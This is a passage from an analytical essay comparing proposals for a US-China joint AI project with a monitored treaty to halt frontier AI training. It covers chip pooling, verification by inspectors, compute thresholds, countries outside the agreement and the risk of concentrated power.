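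This plan would make a secret project less tempting, but Goldstein and Salib don't explain how anyone would find one. Each country would have to be sure that the joint lab was the best, which is the original verification problem. In the illustrative example, State A and State B each pool 60% of their chips. The pool is only 1.7 times as large as everything A could have outside it, so B would still need inspectors to check what A did with its declared chips.

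State A would also dislike the equal split. The two states have a total of 13 million H100-equivalents, so an equal share is 6.5 million each. A keeps 4.0 million at home and B keeps 1.2 million, so B would get the use of 5.3 million pooled chips and A only 2.5 million, although A contributed 77% of the pool. Splitting just the pool equally would be easier for A to accept, but if each state ran its half on its own soil, B could leave the project with 2.1 million more chips than it had at the start. The states could avoid this by running both national versions in neutral countries, if they were willing to depend on foreign data centres for everyday services.

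### Why Belfield would leave China out

Belfield rejects a joint American and Chinese project because AI has major military uses and one side might steal the models. He points out that the expensive projects rivals have worked on together, including the International Space Station and the ITER fusion reactor, are mainly scientific.

The theft objection is weaker against Goldstein and Salib's lab, because they want ideas to flow between the two countries. It is stronger if the United States wants to stay ahead. Belfield spends only about a paragraph on a project with China and doesn't rank it. He compares three Western options in more detail: a private project, an American government project and one run by the United States with its allies. He ranks the allied project first on five of seven qualities, including safety and peacefulness, second on security and last on feasibility. Part of his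 reasoning is that a leader would find it hard to plan a surprise attack while sharing the project with other governments. That would apply at least as strongly if one of those governments were China's.

Belfield does suggest a way to reassure China. An allied project would have to tell its members when a training run will start, how long it will last, and how much compute and which data it will use. It could pass some of this on to China, along with redacted risk assessments and test results. He thinks this could discourage a preventive attack without giving away any advantage.

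The evidence would cover only the training runs that the project chose to describe, so China could learn something about whether the declarations were correct but very little about whether they were complete. Belfield also expects the United States to make the decisions after consulting allies who probably would not have a vote, and he suggests putting the data centres on American soil under American guard. China would be relying on those allies, who might know about a dangerous plan without being able to stop it.

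### What each side would give up

The United States would give up its lead in AI by joining. China's best models trail American frontier models by several months or more, according to Kyle Chan's written testimony to a US House committee. Whether an American government would trade that lead for a share in a joint project depends on how it judges its chances if it keeps competing.

Suppose winning the race is worth 10 to a state, losing it costs L, and sharing the technology is worth 5 to each side. These payoffs are invented. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth

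0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × L

to it. This is less than 5 only if L is above 15, so the leader will share only if it thinks losing is more than one and a half times as bad as winning is good. If it thinks it has a 95% chance of winning, L has to be above 90. The follower, with a 20% chance, prefers sharing however small its loss would be.

Suppose the race also has a 10% chance of ending in a disaster in which both sides lose L, and that a joint project would avoid it. The leader with an 80% chance of winning would share if L were above about 8. A government that fears losing control of AI should therefore be much more willing to share than one that fears only its rival, provided it thinks a joint project would be safer.

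The follower may not want to join either. Chan says Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through manufacturing, healthcare and government services rather than to build artificial general intelligence. If so, China has less reason to want a share in the most powerful possible model. It could lose more by handing over chips that already serve its economy, and it would depend on a project that the United States could leave.

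Some kind of deal can work even if neither side trusts the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research organisation, suggests a more modest arrangement. Each country would do its own safety work and share selected information about emerging threats and ways to test for dangerous abilities. The two countries could agree on this much more easily than on a pool, but neither would learn from it what the other was building.

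### Monitoring without a joint project

The most detailed plan for monitoring comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation whose researchers think superintelligence could wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. They reject a joint project for now because nobody, including an international body, knows how to make superintelligence safe.

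Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, members would have to put every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they were and keep their private owners. Smaller groups of chips might have to move into bigger buildings, but their owners could still use them remotely. The 16-chip limit would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

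The treaty would limit training by the number of calculations:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Members could keep running the models they already had, but could use at most 10²³ calculations to train them further. The United States and China would each have a veto over the technical body that ran the system. Scher and colleagues kept the main thresholds in a later version for a 2026 conference.

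The ban starts at 10²⁴ calculations, a thousandth of the 10²⁷ that Forethought would allow outside its joint project. At the rate assumed earlier, 16 H100s would need about five years to do that many, but State A's 10 million could do them in about four minutes. Inspectors who re-ran random samples of A's work would need about 500,000 samples to have a 98% chance of catching one such run, compared with about 500 for a run of 10²⁷. A serious attempt at superintelligence would probably take much longer than four minutes, but to enforce this limit, inspectors would have to rely mainly on slow connections between chips and on close supervision.

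If monitors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch it off. Such shutdowns could be common at first. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert writing on LessWrong, expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, and that better verification tools would let them reopen. Owners would lose the income from their chips in the meantime, so monitoring is cheaper than pooling only once the tools work.

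The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also ban some research on improving AI, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. They estimate a threefold reduction each year. If that continued, in four years a permitted training run of 10²⁴ calculations could produce a model that would require about 80 times as many today. Approved runs above 10²² calculations could use only methods on an agreed list. Inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers, but a cheating state could evade these interviews.

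In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine what the United States and China could verify between themselves and discuss how to turn broad goals for governing AI into specific claims that can be checked. They describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. Judging by these labels, the first would include inspections and audits, the second cryptographic commitments, and the third monitoring equipment built into data centres. Shih and colleagues caution that the methods vary in maturity and that any practical arrangement needs more research and testing.

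Companies have shown some interest in this work. Amodo reports that on 28 July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. But Scher and colleagues, who propose a treaty, concede that governments do not yet have the political will for one like it.

### Countries outside the agreement

Any deal between the two leaders also has to deal with everyone else. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest country would probably catch up within a couple of years. (It might then take longer to reach superintelligence.)

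Their treaty would normally deny AI chips and chipmaking machines to countries that hadn't joined. Members could own large groups of chips if they accepted monitoring, which would give other countries a reason to join. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. Belfield proposes a similar ban on chip exports to countries without certified AI regulation, partly to prevent any country from becoming an unregulated "compute haven".

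Forethought would offer countries outside the joint project a share of its profits, access to some of its models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. To qualify, a country would have to verifiably stay below 10²⁷ calculations and not attack members. Countries that didn't qualify would be shut out of trade in AI. A joint project can make this kind of offer because it keeps producing new models. Under a halt, outsiders would gain mainly the right to keep using existing models, plus whatever safety the halt provides.

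Taiwan complicates both plans because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Scher and colleagues would copy the arrangement used for nuclear inspections in Taiwan. Taiwan does not belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

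### How pooling and monitoring compare

The table applies both arrangements to State A in the illustrative example. A starts with the 440 sites described earlier, 40 large and 400 small. In the first column, A empties all the small sites and half the large ones, and the pool puts those chips in neutral countries. In the second, A keeps every chip at home but moves those from the small sites into ten new large sites.

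| | 60% of chips pooled | All chips gathered under watch |
|---|---|---|
| Sites to watch | 20 in A, 30 in neutral countries | 50 in A |
| Chips A has if it leaves openly | 4.0 million | 10.0 million |
| Knowledge that could reach B | What B's researchers learn in the project | What inspectors see of A's code and data |
| Chips in A that inspectors must check | 4.0 million | 10.0 million |
| Who controls new frontier models | The joint project | Nobody may train them |

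Both arrangements reduce the number of sites from 440 to 50. The reduction comes from gathering the chips together, so A could benefit from it without giving any of them up.

Neither arrangement would reveal the chips A is hiding. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary declarations would not be enough, because each side would assume the other was holding some back. They also point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total, which counts against the hope that a growing pool will make an old hidden stock harmless. They think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but they are unsure about those with 1,000. If A has 500,000 hidden chips, it could spread them over 500 sites of that smaller size.

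Even the figure of 10,000 is uncertain. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, also uses it but warns that it comes from a single analysis and that deliberate concealment needs more study.

Pooling and monitoring alone differ most in what happens when a state leaves. Under monitoring alone, A could expel the inspectors and still have all 10 million of its chips against B's 3 million. If A left the pool, it would have 4 million against the 9 million held by B and the project together. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country might break their treaty and build superintelligence before others could stop it, but they argue that members could more easily disable chips gathered in a few known places, perhaps with remote off-switches. If the switches failed, B might have to choose between letting A go ahead and attacking data centres on A's territory.

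But this advantage comes more from where the chips are and who guards them than from joint ownership. A could keep legal title to 6.0 million chips, place them in neutral countries and use them remotely for its own work. It would still lose them if it left the agreement, as long as the host countries honored their commitments. The two states could do this without merging their laboratories, so their researchers would not take home what they had learned from each other.

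Monitoring could expose more commercial secrets than pooling, since inspectors would visit all of A's large data centres. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations, the draft treaty would require developers to show inspectors all their training code and data, though inspectors could not take copies away. The treaty would let automated checks replace some visits to military sites. Pooling would protect military secrets less than the table suggests, because A would probably keep its most sensitive chips among the 4.0 million that stay at home.

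Only a joint project would let both states keep advancing while each knew it had access to the same frontier model, and let their researchers work side by side. The 1946 nuclear consultants' "red light" works under either a joint project or a halt. In one way it is simpler under a halt, because inspectors who find a large new training run don't have to check whether the joint project authorised it.

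The choice between a joint project and a monitored halt depends partly on whether AI should keep advancing. Goldstein and Salib think states will never give up the benefits of better AI, while Scher and colleagues think the danger is too great to continue. The halt could also lead to a joint project, since Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for lifting it might be a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. By then states would already have counted their chips and gathered them under monitoring, so a joint project would be much easier to start.

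### Concentrated power and lost competition

A successful pool would give one organisation control of the most powerful AI in the world. Whoever ran that organisation might dominate everyone else, and it would have no competitor to offer an alternative or expose its mistakes.

Forethought expects an international project to reduce racing, allow more time to manage dangers and protect models better from theft than regulated private companies would. But the project could also lead to abuses of power and less innovation. Compared with a purely American government project, an international one would limit any single country's power, but it would be more bureaucratic and might fall behind or make serious mistakes. Forethought tentatively concludes that an international project is the best feasible option, though concentration of power is among its main hesitations.

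It replies that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than one country acting alone, because members would fear one another and insist on checks, and most democratic leaders do not want to be dictators. If, for illustration, each of nine leaders independently had a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the project, the chance that at least five of them did would be less than 0.1%. This protection works only where a majority of leaders has to agree. In Forethought's project, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone, so the risk on those would still be 10%.

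Forethought's proposal includes safeguards besides voting rules. Major decisions would include limits on the AI's values, for example to stop it from being loyal to one country or person. The treaty would also be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of the arrival of artificial general intelligence or by 2045, whichever came first. This would give members a chance to correct a bad design, unless by then the project had become too powerful to change.

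The arguments about competition are less developed. Goldstein and Salib think bringing the best researchers together would speed up the exchange of ideas. Forethought proposes that the project hire one or more companies to do the work. Several companies could compete for contracts and check each other's results. But Belfield notes that his favourite model, the F-35 fighter programme, became notorious for running late and over budget. A joint AI project with no rivals would be under even less pressure to avoid delays and overspending.

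The objection also partly applies to monitoring. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, an international body would approve training runs, track researchers and possibly have the power to switch chips off. They admit that governments could misuse these powers, but reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. That is a good argument against an unrestrained race, but a weaker one against Forethought's project, which would also try to prevent that outcome.

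Forethought's argument about democracies would not cover a pool run by the United States and China. If every major decision needed both governments' approval, each could stop the other from seizing control, which may be a stronger check than anything in Forethought's voting rules. But that arrangement would not protect other countries, or American and Chinese citizens, if the two governments agreed to use the project against them.
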